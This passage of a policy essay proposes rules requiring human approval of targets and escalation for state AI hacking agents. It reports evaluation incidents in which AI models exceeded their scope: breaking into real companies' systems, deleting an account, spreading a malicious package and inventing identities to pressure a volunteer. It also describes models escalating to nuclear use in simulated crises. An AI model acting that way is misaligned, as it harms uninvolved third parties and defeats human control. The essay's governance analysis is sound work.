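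Of these instruments, only a treaty could make the lack of human approval a breach of international law in peacetime, even when an intrusion did no damage. A treaty would also normally outlast a change of government. But Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, argues that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the effort to write even voluntary norms. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements on information security at the July session, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). This does not show that Russia would support this rule, since it opposed binding limits on autonomous weapons at the Geneva review conference in November 2026.

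A treaty on approving intrusions would also have to mention spying, which governments rarely admit to. Some victims would object that a rule on how to authorize a break-in implies that break-ins are acceptable. Drafters can answer this with a clause stating that authorization under the treaty does not make an operation lawful. The ICRC similarly tells states that humanitarian law never legitimizes aggression.

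A political declaration does not need ratification, and states can join one at a time. It suits a group of allies who already agree on most of the content. To be useful, it would have to name intelligence services as well as armed forces, because otherwise it would not cover the largest share of state hacking. The record of the military AI texts suggests that China and Russia would stay out, and perhaps the United States too.

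Parallel national statements need even less. Two governments publish the same sentence on the same day, each about its own conduct, as Biden and Xi in effect did in 2024. Each could, for example, say that no AI agent under its control will enter a foreign organization's network unless an authorized official has approved that organization as a target. This would reveal no operation and would not require either government to accept the other's definition of espionage. But either government could drop or reinterpret the sentence without breaking any law.

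A state can also adopt the rule alone. Nayak and colleagues point out that willing states could pilot all three of their proposals before any treaty exists. The usual objection, that this would give an advantage to rivals who let their agents act without human control, may hold for some defensive work, but spying operations can usually wait for an officer's approval. A state also gets part of the benefit whatever its rivals do, because the rule makes its own agent less likely to start a crisis its leaders did not want.

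National policy is therefore the best place to begin, provided the government publishes the rule's central sentence in words that other governments can copy. Details such as the ranks of the approving officers can stay secret. If a rival publishes the same sentence, the two states have parallel statements with almost no diplomatic effort. A treaty makes more sense later, once states have some way to show that they comply.

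### Oversight at home

Unlike foreign governments, domestic overseers have access to the files. A parliamentary committee, judge or inspector with the right clearance can compare an officer's approval with the log of what the agent did. Sahoo suggests a workable division of information, in which the technical details would stay classified but civilian overseers would learn that an incident had happened, who was accountable and what the service had done about it.

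The timing of oversight will have to change as well. A judge who approves a warrant sees a plan, and an agent may depart from it within an hour. The Netherlands already does part of its checking of human hackers during the operation, under a temporary law in force since July 2024. The law covers intelligence operations against countries with offensive cyber programmes, and it lets the supervisory body order the service to stop. It was controversial because it relaxed some of the checks required beforehand. For AI agents, a state would need checks both before and during an operation, since a check during the operation cannot undo an earlier choice of target.

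Even good domestic oversight protects foreigners only indirectly. A US congressional committee will want to know if an agent strayed into an American water company, but it has less reason to investigate when the victim is a clinic in Brazil, whose patients do not vote in US elections. A president or prime minister can also weaken oversight, as President Trump did in 2018 when he loosened the rules for approving cyber operations.

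Domestic oversight can substitute for international checks mainly between allies who know each other's institutions. Britain might accept a Dutch supervisor's assurance that officers approved every target. China has little reason to accept the same assurance from a US Senate committee, and the United States would give even less weight to one from a body that answers to the Chinese Communist Party.

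## Drafting the rule on choosing targets

A government may promise to approve every organization its AI agents enter. To keep that promise, its lawyers and officers have to decide whether the promise covers a server that the organization rents, or a supplier whose computers the agent passes through to reach the target. Their answers determine the scope of each authorization, meaning the targets, actions, places and period it covers.

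### Organization, network, machine or account

The narrower the target an official approves, the more the official has to know beforehand, such as which machine holds the documents.

Suppose an intelligence service wants a foreign trade ministry's negotiating papers, and its agent passes through 12 machines to get them. The first four are on one network and belong to a contractor that looks after the ministry's computers. The agent finds a password there and uses it to enter a company that rents cloud computing to the ministry and many other customers, where it uses three machines, also on one network. It then goes through five machines at the ministry, three on the office network and two on a separate archive network. The last machine holds the papers.

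| What the official approved at the start | Machines covered | Machines not covered | Fresh decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry | 5 | 7 | 2: the contractor and the cloud company |
| The ministry's archive network | 2 | 10 | 3: the contractor's network, the cloud company's network and the ministry's office network |
| The machine that holds the papers | 1 | 11 | 11: every other machine |

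Most of the 11 decisions in the machine-level version would add little. Once an official has decided that the contractor is worth breaking into, they learn something new from its other machines only if one does something unexpected, such as running a clinic's appointments. Drafters who favor the stricter rule can fairly answer that nobody will notice the clinic without looking. But officials who face a stream of nearly identical requests will probably start approving them without reading them.

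Organization-level approval requires only two new decisions, but these carry the most political weight because each brings in a company that has no part in the trade talks. The danger is that the agent may enter any machine in the ministry, including one that clears goods through the ports. The word "organization" could also cover a whole national government, and an official who approved one as a target would approve every ministry, embassy and state hospital at once. The rule should therefore define an organization as the smallest body that manages its own computer systems.

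Networks are a poor legal unit because outsiders often cannot tell where a network ends until they are inside it, and its owner can change the boundaries overnight. Accounts are a useful unit where many customers share the same machines. A diplomat's mailbox at a commercial email provider may be on the same machine as thousands of other people's, so an official should approve access to the mailbox, not the whole machine. That approval should cover reading the mailbox, but not using passwords found there to get into other accounts or systems.

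The best rule would probably require human approval of every target organization, and also of the particular machine or account wherever interference could do serious harm.

### A list or a class

The official could approve a list of machines or a class, such as "servers of this ministry". Lists are easier to check, because an inspector can compare them with the agent's log. Nayak and colleagues score how well a state can predict its agent's behaviour and give the top mark only if the state can list the targets in advance. But if the ministry replaces its archive server, the list won't include the new machine that holds the papers. Operators who have had this problem may start listing every machine they might conceivably need.

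The case for classes is that nobody can plan an intrusion in such detail. Jansen argues in Radboud University's *Onderzoek naar privacy en cybersecurity* that people who start a hacking operation do not really know what they will find inside. The Netherlands compromises in its temporary law on countries with offensive cyber programmes, Staatsblad's *Tijdelijke wet onderzoeken AIVD en MIVD naar landen met een offensief cyberprogramma* (2024). Approval to hack one machine also covers another that the same person or organization uses, if it replaces or supplements the first, but the service must tell the watchdog immediately. In the example, approval for the archive machine would probably extend to the ministry's other four machines, but not to the contractor's.

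The watchdog can halt the operation and order the data destroyed, but the minister has three days to answer a provisional ruling and three more to carry out the final one. The agents in the Taiwan intrusion of July 2026 completed their whole operation in about four days.

Human teams have had trouble with broad approvals too. *On the use of the investigatory power to hack* (2017), by the Dutch watchdog CTIVD, reviewed dozens of hacking operations from 2015 and found the vast majority lawful. But in some cases the services had described the target or its computers too generally, and in a few they had exceeded their authorization. CTIVD attributed most of the isolated violations and careless practices to time pressure after gaining access, or to staff who did not know the legal conditions well. The services can give an agent the full conditions, but it would add machines far more often than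 a human team.

A Dutch draft law from August 2026 would loosen approval further. Once the government had formally designated a foreign service as an adversary, Dutch agencies could pursue anyone they thought was working for it, and the watchdog would check afterwards (DutchNews.nl, *Dutch spy agencies to get more powers against foreign enemies*, 2026). The defence minister, Dilan Yesilgöz, argued that hackers are gone by the time the agencies have permission to follow them. That is a real problem when targets keep moving, but an AI agent that decided who seemed to be working for the adversary would be making the judgment that a human-control rule reserves for people.

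A class of targets is acceptable if records show which machines belong to it, such as every machine at the internet addresses registered to a ministry. "Servers that support trade policy" is too vague, because the agent would have to decide which servers qualify. A drafter could allow a class only if two officers with the same records would list the same machines, and could also cap the number of machines.

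### Stepping stones

A stepping stone is a machine that an intruder enters only to get to another one. If the rule exempted stepping stones, the official in the example could approve the ministry and decide nothing else, and the agent would still have broken into seven machines at two companies that nobody had considered. Operators would like the exemption because routes change quickly and the agent takes no documents from the companies.

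The companies may still be harmed. *Dutch Intelligence and Security Law*, a critical commentary on the Dutch changes, objects that the services no longer have to describe the technical risks of a hack to the regulator. Those risks include damage to third parties' systems and the possibility that other hackers will use whatever the service has installed, and an official who is never told about the contractor cannot weigh either one.

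Each request for approval could expose the agent, so it is more practical to require approval once for each new organization on the route than for every stepping-stone machine. The official should know why the agent needs to go through that organization and should limit what it does there, for instance by forbidding it to copy the organization's files and requiring it to remove its software when it leaves.

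The rule also has to define entry, because everything sent over the internet crosses other people's equipment. CTIVD defines breaking in as entering a computer system against the will and without the authorization of the party that has title to it. Under this definition, a contractor's machine that the agent opens with a stolen password is a stepping stone. Telephone company equipment that only carries the agent's traffic is not, and neither is a server that the intelligence service rents under a false name, provided that the rental contract counts as permission.

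### Cloud companies, suppliers and neutral countries

Suppose that one of the cloud company's three machines is a server that only the ministry uses. Approval to target the ministry covers that server if the rule goes by use, as the Dutch law does, but not if it goes by ownership. Going by use therefore brings the number of machines covered from five to six of the 12. Use is the better test because governments now rent so much of their computing, but the approval should cover only what the ministry alone uses. The cloud company's other two machines still need a separate decision because they control the servers of all its customers, and an agent that had taken them over could reach a bank or a hospital.

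Suppliers pose the same problem. In 2017, the makers of the NotPetya malware, whom the United States and Britain identified as Russian military intelligence, distributed it through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. It then spread to almost any vulnerable machine it could reach, so nobody could have listed the victims in advance. They included the Danish shipping company Maersk, and the Russian oil company Rosneft also reported being hit. An official who approves a supplier as a stepping stone should therefore also name the customer that the agent may reach through it, and should not let the agent send anything to the supplier's customers in general.

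A strict rule on neutral countries would require a new decision whenever the agent entered a machine in one. This would protect relations with governments that have no part in the dispute, but an agent that was unsure where machines were located would have to stop repeatedly. If the rule ignored location, a neutral government might discover that a foreign agent had been using a company in its territory to attack a neighbour.

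A workable compromise is for the rule to use the country where the organization is based, and also the machine's location when the agent has good evidence of it. If the organization or the machine appears to be in a third country, someone with the authority to weigh relations with that country should decide, which will often mean asking the foreign ministry.

### When an approval ends

The loosest rule would let an approval last until the agent achieved its goal. This suits espionage, which can take months, but the operation may gradually turn into one that nobody approved. CTIVD found that the director of the Dutch military service could extend hacking operations without going back to the minister, so an operation could depart from what the minister had authorized. In one case this was unlawful. The civilian service did ask its minister for extensions, but its requests left out the latest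 developments. Requiring renewals is only worthwhile if the official sees which machines the agent has entered since the last approval and what it plans to do next.

If approvals are very short, an official who renews the same operation every week will soon stop reading the file, and an approval may expire while the agent is out of contact. Operators therefore have to build an end date into the agent, as Stuxnet's makers did when they programmed it to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. Once its approval expires, an AI agent should enter no new systems and withdraw safely.

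Some events should end an approval early. If the trade talks finish in the third week, the service's reason for being in the ministry ends too. An approval should also end if the target disappears or changes hands. Cloud companies can reassign an internet address to a new customer within minutes, so an agent that relies on last month's address may break into a stranger's server. The agent should confirm who is using a machine each time before it breaks in.

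### Targets that nobody may approve

A rule can forbid particular effects or particular kinds of target. According to Just Security, the US memorandum that lets companies hack foreign criminal groups forbids operations likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force. A ban on effects allows harmless spying, but it works only if officials can predict what the agent will do. A ban on hacking hospitals is easier to apply, though hostile hackers might respond by working from a hospital's server. A ban covering the whole health sector would also prevent an intelligence service from reading a health ministry's emails about vaccine prices.

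Nayak and colleagues offer a formula in which the required level of human control rises with the probability that the target is civilian. A system needs a score of 0.98 out of 1 for a wholly civilian target, and even the well-governed system they invented for comparison scores 0.91. They acknowledge that the weights behind these numbers are illustrative. The formula was meant for weapons used against civilian infrastructure. If a drafter applied it to peacetime spying, it would rule out almost everything, because the ministry, the contractor and the cloud company in the example are all civilian.

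A short list of banned targets is more likely to survive. It could cover systems where a mistake might kill people or look like preparation for a nuclear strike, such as emergency call centres, nuclear command and safety systems, and the systems hospitals use to treat patients. The ban should cover entering these systems as well as damaging them, even when an agent would enter one only to reach another target. It would apply only to AI agents, so a government that felt it had to spy on one of these systems could still use a human team.

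### How agents leave their scope

A hacking operation that damages only its intended target can still enter other systems. Stuxnet was precise in what it damaged, but it copied itself onto tens of thousands of computers that had nothing to do with Natanz. An AI agent can also misread its instructions or fill in whatever they leave out.

Anthropic describes four cases of this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. In tests of hacking skill, Claude models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machine. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real organizations' systems. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

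An authorization should identify a target by more than its name. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its assigned target before it came across a real company with almost the same name. The model downloaded the email addresses of the company's users and deleted an account. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and the same mistake occurred in three other runs of the test.

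When Anthropic's researchers replayed part of this attack, the model acted against the company's site in about 69% of attempts. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator stopped the model completely. The notice would be less useful in a state operation, because an intelligence service's agent never has the owner's permission and its operators would have to train or instruct it to ignore such notices.

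In two of the incidents, the model lost its target. In one, an unreleased research model was attacking a machine that the test's designers had set to shut down after 24 hours. After the shutdown, the model scanned about 9,000 targets for an alternative, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It decided that machines at neighbouring addresses had been set up for other contestants, and it broke into one. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name, but it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the researchers' replays of that moment.

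An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command to do so did not work, and it went on to break into a third party's machine. When the researchers later replayed the other model's run with a permitted way to give up, that model always used it within four turns of finding its target gone. A rule should therefore require operators to give every agent a working way to end the job, and to instruct it to do so when no approved target is left.

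Claude Mythos 5 reached systems that it had not chosen. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. A rule that covered only the machines an agent picks would miss those 15 systems. The definition of a target should include any system that will foreseeably run the agent's code.

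The rule should also cover people whom the agent deceives. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 test runs, according to its *Incident Report*. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused.

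In July, Anthropic thought that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. Its later experiments are less encouraging. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 mid-attack that only systems named in the task were in scope, it stopped at once 90% of the time, but only 40% if the reminder was three turns old. A limit stated at the start might work better than one added halfway through, but in simulated tests where the only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and two newer models did so in about a third. Anthropic warns that these tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour and that the models said they believed the situation was somehow fake.

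None of these incidents was a state operation, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, so we can't use the incidents to estimate how often a military agent with a proper target list would attack systems outside it. But they are good evidence that a written limit is not enough by itself. The rule should also require controls that work regardless of the agent's reasoning, such as a filter that blocks connections to unapproved addresses.

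The clearest case of an agent changing its own target comes from a hacker in Zhuhai, China. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, recovered the hacker's files after the agent accidentally exposed them online. The agent, which ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek, first looked for servers running a program called Langflow. It found 84 and could not break into any. It then compared ten families of software, chose one called n8n because a popular attack on it was available, and found 25,209 n8n systems in China. It checked about 40 of them and found three running vulnerable versions, but could not break into those either.

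UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) states that the hacker was not part of a state programme and that he sent one instruction and walked away. The claim about one instruction goes a little beyond the evidence, because Unit 42 reports only that it could not recover any further instructions. It is also doubtful that the agent left its scope, because if the hacker asked for any vulnerable server, the switch to n8n was within the request. An intelligence service that approved "systems useful for learning about the trade talks" would have the same problem, because its agent could move from the ministry to a bank or a newspaper without exceeding the approval.

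Even a well-drafted authorization will sometimes fail, so the rule should also require operators to report failures. Just Security proposes that officials tell congressional committees whenever a company's agent exceeds its limits under the US programme. The same duty should apply to a state's own agents and cover intrusions that did no damage, because a service that hears only about harmful accidents will learn too late that its agents have been choosing their own targets.

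## Drafting the rule on escalation

An agent that stays on its approved machines can still start a crisis, for example by wiping an archive that its operators sent it to copy. The rule therefore also has to specify when a person must decide again before the agent changes what it does to an approved target.

### A ladder of severity

In the 1960s the strategist Herman Kahn described the route to nuclear war as a ladder of 44 rungs. Seven rungs are probably enough for an intrusion. The ranks in the table are suggestions for peacetime.

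| Step | What the agent does | Fresh authorization? | Lowest rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking | Studies the target's systems from outside | No | Team leader |
| Entering | Gets onto a machine it has no right to use | Yes, for each new organization | Senior officer |
| Staying | Leaves software or an account behind so that it can return | No, if the entry approval allows it and has an end date | Senior officer |
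| Copying | Takes documents or messages | Only for material outside the entry approval, or personal data in bulk | Senior officer; head of the service for bulk data |
| Preparing to disrupt | Acquires the means to stop or alter a system | Yes | Minister |
| Disrupting | Stops or alters a system in a way the victim can reverse | Yes, for each system and effect | Minister, after consulting the foreign ministry |
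| Destroying | Erases data for good or damages equipment | Yes, for each system and effect | Head of government |

The approver's rank should match what that person can judge and answer for. A team leader knows whether a ministry's defenders are likely to notice a scan, but has no authority to decide that a power cut is worth the risk of a crisis. Sending every step to the minister would not make the rule safer, because routine requests, such as those to copy folders, would crowd out the few that matter.

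The order of the steps is only approximate. Copying a whole population's health records may do more lasting harm than stopping a mail server for two minutes. An operation can also escalate while staying on the same step, for example if the agent copies documents from one ministry and then from forty. A large increase in the number of victims, or any danger to life, should therefore trigger a new decision, whichever step the operation is on.

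Whether a step counts as escalation also depends on how the victim sees it. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, define escalation as an increase in conflict that crosses thresholds "considered significant by one or more of the participants". Under that definition, an officer cannot treat a step as minor just because their own service considers it routine.

Approval for one step should not cover the next. If a minister has let an agent stop a mail server for an hour, the agent may not wipe the server instead, even if wiping it would work better. Just Security warns that it is difficult to calibrate an operation to stay below a legal threshold such as the use of force. The request should therefore state the longest outage the minister would be accepting and how the system will recover. If nobody knows whether the victim could reverse the damage, the minister's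 staff should treat the operation as destruction.

### Why preparing to disrupt is the hardest line

A state can build and test a missile at home, but much of the preparation for a serious cyberattack has to happen inside the victim's network, often for months. Armed forces call this operational preparation of the environment. The Pentagon's 2010 definition, which Buchanan and Cunningham quote, includes learning how a network is configured and securing future access to it. Spies do both as well. The definition separates preparation from spying only by purpose, calling preparation a "non-intelligence" function.

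Purpose is a poor test for an AI agent, because a map it makes of a power company's network is equally useful for spying and sabotage. There is some evidence that the hackers behind Ukraine's first blackout, in 2015, started out spying.

A drafter can instead define preparation by acts that an inspector could find in the agent's log:

- writing or placing code, or saving commands, that would stop or alter one of the target's systems
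- testing such an effect, even on one machine
- entering systems that control physical equipment, such as a power station's
- keeping access after the reason for spying has ended.

This definition will include some operations that are only espionage. A service might enter a power company's control systems just to learn how much electricity a weapons plant uses. Requiring a minister's approval is still reasonable in such a case, because the company's government would be unlikely to believe that the service was only spying.

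The definition also has a gap, since an agent that can write destructive code in minutes does not need to place any in advance. Once it has an administrator's password and a map of the network, it may be ready to disrupt the target without having done anything on the list. Operators can narrow the gap by giving spying agents read-only access where possible and by running a separate program that blocks commands to delete files or shut down machines. They cannot close it completely, because an administrator's password usually allows both reading and deleting.

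### What the victim sees

Ben Buchanan called the wider problem the "cybersecurity dilemma". A state may break into another state's networks partly to protect itself, but the other state cannot tell this from preparation for an attack, so it feels threatened. Air University's *Operational Preparation of the Homeland* interprets the "Typhoon" hacking campaigns as preparation to delay American forces in a crisis and weaken public confidence in the government.

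The danger is greatest in a crisis. Defenders search their networks harder and may find an intruder that has been there for years. Their leaders then have to decide quickly whether an attack is coming, and some may think it safest to strike first. Buchanan and Cunningham explain that the intruding state cannot easily reassure these leaders, because its signals may not arrive and the leaders have little reason to believe them.

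A human decision that the victim cannot see does not change this. The decision is useful earlier, when the minister may refuse to put an agent in a power company's control systems at all. The rule should also require ministers to review agents already in such systems when relations with the target state start to worsen. Waiting for a crisis would be risky, because a burst of messages sent to withdraw an agent can look like preparation for an attack.

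It is unclear how often a misreading of this kind would lead to war. Most studies have found little connection between cyberattacks and escalation. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* examines the more optimistic argument that states can use reversible operations to bargain without bloodshed. Buchanan and Cunningham answer that the United States and China had not had a military crisis since they developed these capabilities, so the data could not show what would happen in one. The objection is fair but does not show that the danger is large. The case for requiring a minister's approval rests more on the small burden it would impose, since few spying operations need access to a power station's controls.

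### Language models in simulated crises

An agent allowed to escalate on its own would have to judge when escalation is wise. The published simulations concern military and nuclear crises, and none tests a live intrusion. The best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had five models of the time run simulated nations. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight nations chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days, in some games after a cyberattack. All five models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear weapons.

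In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the eight concessions available.

Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The game also occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model, so its opponent could not distinguish the accident from a deliberate attack. GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war twice, both times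 because the game had replaced its less extreme choice.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. Their AI players avoided war in a border dispute, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that escalation depends more on the objective than on the model. They cannot be sure, because they ran each version only a few times and let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

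The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Benjamin Jensen, Ian Reynolds and colleagues (2026), gave eight models 9,514 multiple-choice prompts based on 151 scenarios, five times each. In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of those prompts. The rates of nuclear threat or use look much lower than Payne's, but Payne's games averaged about 16 turns and gave both players many chances to escalate.

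Some of the escalation in such games may come from the referee. In the game that Rivera and colleagues ran, a language model also acted as referee, deciding what happened after each move, and *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among the ways these games fail. An essay in War on the Rocks objects that games between language models provide data on the models and not on real crises. This matters less here, because a drafter wants to know how the models behave.

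The percentages do not apply to hacking. In a game, a model that orders a nuclear strike has read a description of that option. An agent that restarts a server may not know that a hospital depends on it, so even a cautious model could escalate by mistake.

The effects of objectives and deadlines are more relevant, because a hacking agent always has an objective and often a time limit. Its instructions should require it to accept failure rather than escalate. The inconsistent answers are also a reason not to treat restraint in a few tests as grounds for letting an agent escalate on its own. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that there is no way to verify that an advanced model will not cause catastrophic escalation in military use.

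Officials can also escalate because of a model's mistake. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a US intelligence report from spring 2026, during the war with Iran, which falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report's author had used AI, and the military began planning a response. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) adds that the military planned to intercept the ship by force, and stresses that the language model was under direct human supervision. A request to disrupt a system should therefore support its main facts with at least one source other than the agent.

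### The speed objection

Critics argue that a state that waits for approval will lose to one that lets its agents act at once. *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare* (Wilson and Donnelly, 2026) calls meaningful human control "largely an illusion" at machine speed. Much of its evidence on speed comes from technology companies, and it acknowledges that fully autonomous warfare between AI systems is not yet possible. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives a stronger example. An electricity grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop the failure spreading, which is too fast for any official to approve.

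That example is about defence, and an attacker usually has more time. Three approvals that take eight hours each would delay an operation by a day. That adds less than 1% to a four-month spying operation, but a quarter to a four-day one like the Taiwan intrusion. Even then, the delay matters only if something is about to change, for example if the target's engineers are about to repair the flaw that the agent needs. A duty officer with authority to approve new organizations could shorten the wait to minutes. The service would still lose some opportunities, and a government that adopts the rule should accept this.

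#### Advance approval

Officials can also approve an action before it is needed. For example, a senior officer might authorize the agent to copy the remaining documents quickly, at greater risk of detection, if the ministry's defenders start to remove it. The agent then does not have to wait for approval, and a person has still made the decision.

Conditional approval works only if the agent can reliably recognize the condition. "If the defenders disable your account" is clear enough, but "if war appears imminent" would leave the agent to make the political judgment that the rule reserves for people. The approval should also specify the target, the most severe action allowed and an end date.

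#### Exempting defence

The rule can let automated systems defend a state's own computers without human approval. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes an experiment in which an attacker kept returning with an administrator's stolen password. When ending the attacker's session didn't work, the defending language model isolated the machine and recommended changing the password. This response was more severe, but it affected only the defender's own network, so no foreign government would have grounds to object.

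Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that automatically blocking or rerouting traffic, even in defence, may disrupt a neighbouring country's systems before anyone can warn its operators. They want human authorization for changes to the most safety-critical equipment, such as physical switches. The exemption for defence should also exclude any action likely to cause serious disruption abroad, unless the operators on both sides have agreed to it beforehand.

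### Striking back at the attacker's server

These exceptions could leave very little of the rule. Suppose a foreign agent is attacking a power company, and the government's defensive agent traces the attack to a server abroad. The defensive agent could break in and shut the server down within seconds. But the server may belong to a clinic in a third country, and hackers may be using it without the clinic's knowledge.

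If the exemption covered anything done for a defensive purpose, it would cover this counter-attack and a lot of other hacking. Since 2018, for example, the Pentagon has used the phrase "defend forward" for operations that disrupt hostile hackers at the source, including in foreign networks. The exemption should therefore cover only what the agent does on machines that the state owns or whose owners have consented. The counter-attack would then need approval both for entering a new organization's systems and for disrupting its server.

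The same test works for decoys. A fake document that only wastes an intruder's time is exempt, but one with hidden code that runs on the intruder's computer is not.

The defender loses little by waiting for approval to strike back. Its agent can usually cut the connection at its own end within milliseconds, without entering anyone else's system. Shutting down the attacker's server might also protect other victims, but an official can often make that decision within an hour. If the attacker has already planted code that runs by itself inside the power company, disabling the server will not stop that code.

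Advance approval could do more damage to the rule. A minister could sign an order in January to disable any server that attacks the power grid that year. A person would formally have authorized every counter-attack, but the agent would decide who was attacking and which servers to shut down. An advance approval should count only if the minister knew, when signing it, which systems the agent might affect and the worst it might do to each.

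A narrower order could pass that test. Once analysts have investigated a server and established who uses it, the minister could let the agent shut it down for up to six hours if the server sends commands to the power company's network during the next seven days. The agent would first have to confirm that the same people still used the server.

The approval should also expire after one use. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, describe a stable system as one in which a push in one direction produces pressure back towards the starting point. Two agents with standing permission to strike back could do the opposite, with each response provoking another. If each response took a minute, they could exchange thirty in the half hour an officer might need to reach the control room. If even one side used single-use approvals, its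 agent would strike back once and then wait for a person to approve another strike.

Single-use approvals would probably be too restrictive in a war, when enemy hackers may change servers faster than ministers can name the new ones. A commander might then need to approve a whole class of targets for a day, such as every machine on a known enemy military network. These broader approvals give the agent much more freedom, so governments should put them in a separate wartime rule that officials cannot invoke in peacetime.

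## Making the human decision a real one

A cyber command can obtain human approval for every target and every escalation and still leave the decisions to its agents. Suppose the rule requires an authorized officer to approve each organization before an agent enters it. The command puts one officer at a screen where a new request appears every twenty seconds. Each request gives the organization's name and the agent's recommendation, and the officer clicks "approve". The officer has decided almost nothing, even though the records will show a named officer, a target and a time for every intrusion, as the rule requires.

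Other approvals are empty for different reasons. The agent may have already tested its route into the target before it asks, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign. The software may treat a minute without a reply as consent, or the officer may be too junior to refuse something a commander wants. A rule therefore has to regulate the conditions under which officers decide, including their workload, the information they get and what the agent does while it waits.

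### How much one officer can review

In its public summary of the 2025 campaign, Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". If that means four to six decisions for each target, five is a reasonable rough figure. The table assumes 30 targets and a combined rate of two agent actions a second, which is modest for that campaign. All the figures are illustrative.

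| What the officer approves | Approvals | Time for each | Officer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five decisions for each of 30 targets | 150 | 10 minutes | 25 hours for the whole campaign |
| Every action, for one hour of the agents' work | 7,200 | 10 seconds | 20 hours |
| Every action, for one hour of the agents' work | 7,200 | 10 minutes | 1,200 hours |

One officer could make the 150 decisions in a working week. In an operation as short as the four-day Taiwan intrusion, the same decisions would take more than six hours a day, and some requests would arrive at night. If the agents are ready to break into all 30 targets on the same afternoon, the officer will reach the last request almost five hours after the first, and anyone who can see the queue will be tempted to hurry.

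Approving every action is impractical even at ten seconds each, because twenty officers would have to work without a break to keep up. Ten seconds is enough to read a command but rarely enough to find out whose computer it will affect. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute, explains that checking every action gives up the agents' speed, while checking too rarely lets errors build up unnoticed. It treats the right level of checking as an open research problem. Approving only targets and escalation is a workable compromise because the number of requests depends on how many organizations the agents enter and how often they escalate, not on how many actions they take in between.

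The rule should also limit the number of agents according to the number of officers. A command might allow each officer at most 20 requests a shift, so 150 requests would take eight officer shifts. If more requests arrive than the officers can handle, the agents wait or the command starts fewer operations. Without a cap, the command can add agents at almost no cost, and officers will give each decision less attention.

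### How well people judge a machine's advice

Even an officer with enough time may defer to the agent. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for this bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

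Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from the AI system, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much.

The study is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears, because people who switched to correct advice did nothing wrong. Participants also identified only about half of the practice aircraft correctly, about as many as they would have by guessing, so deferring to an adviser may have been sensible. An officer approving intrusions should know the subject better and have minutes to decide.

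Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Those rounds include many in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI background.

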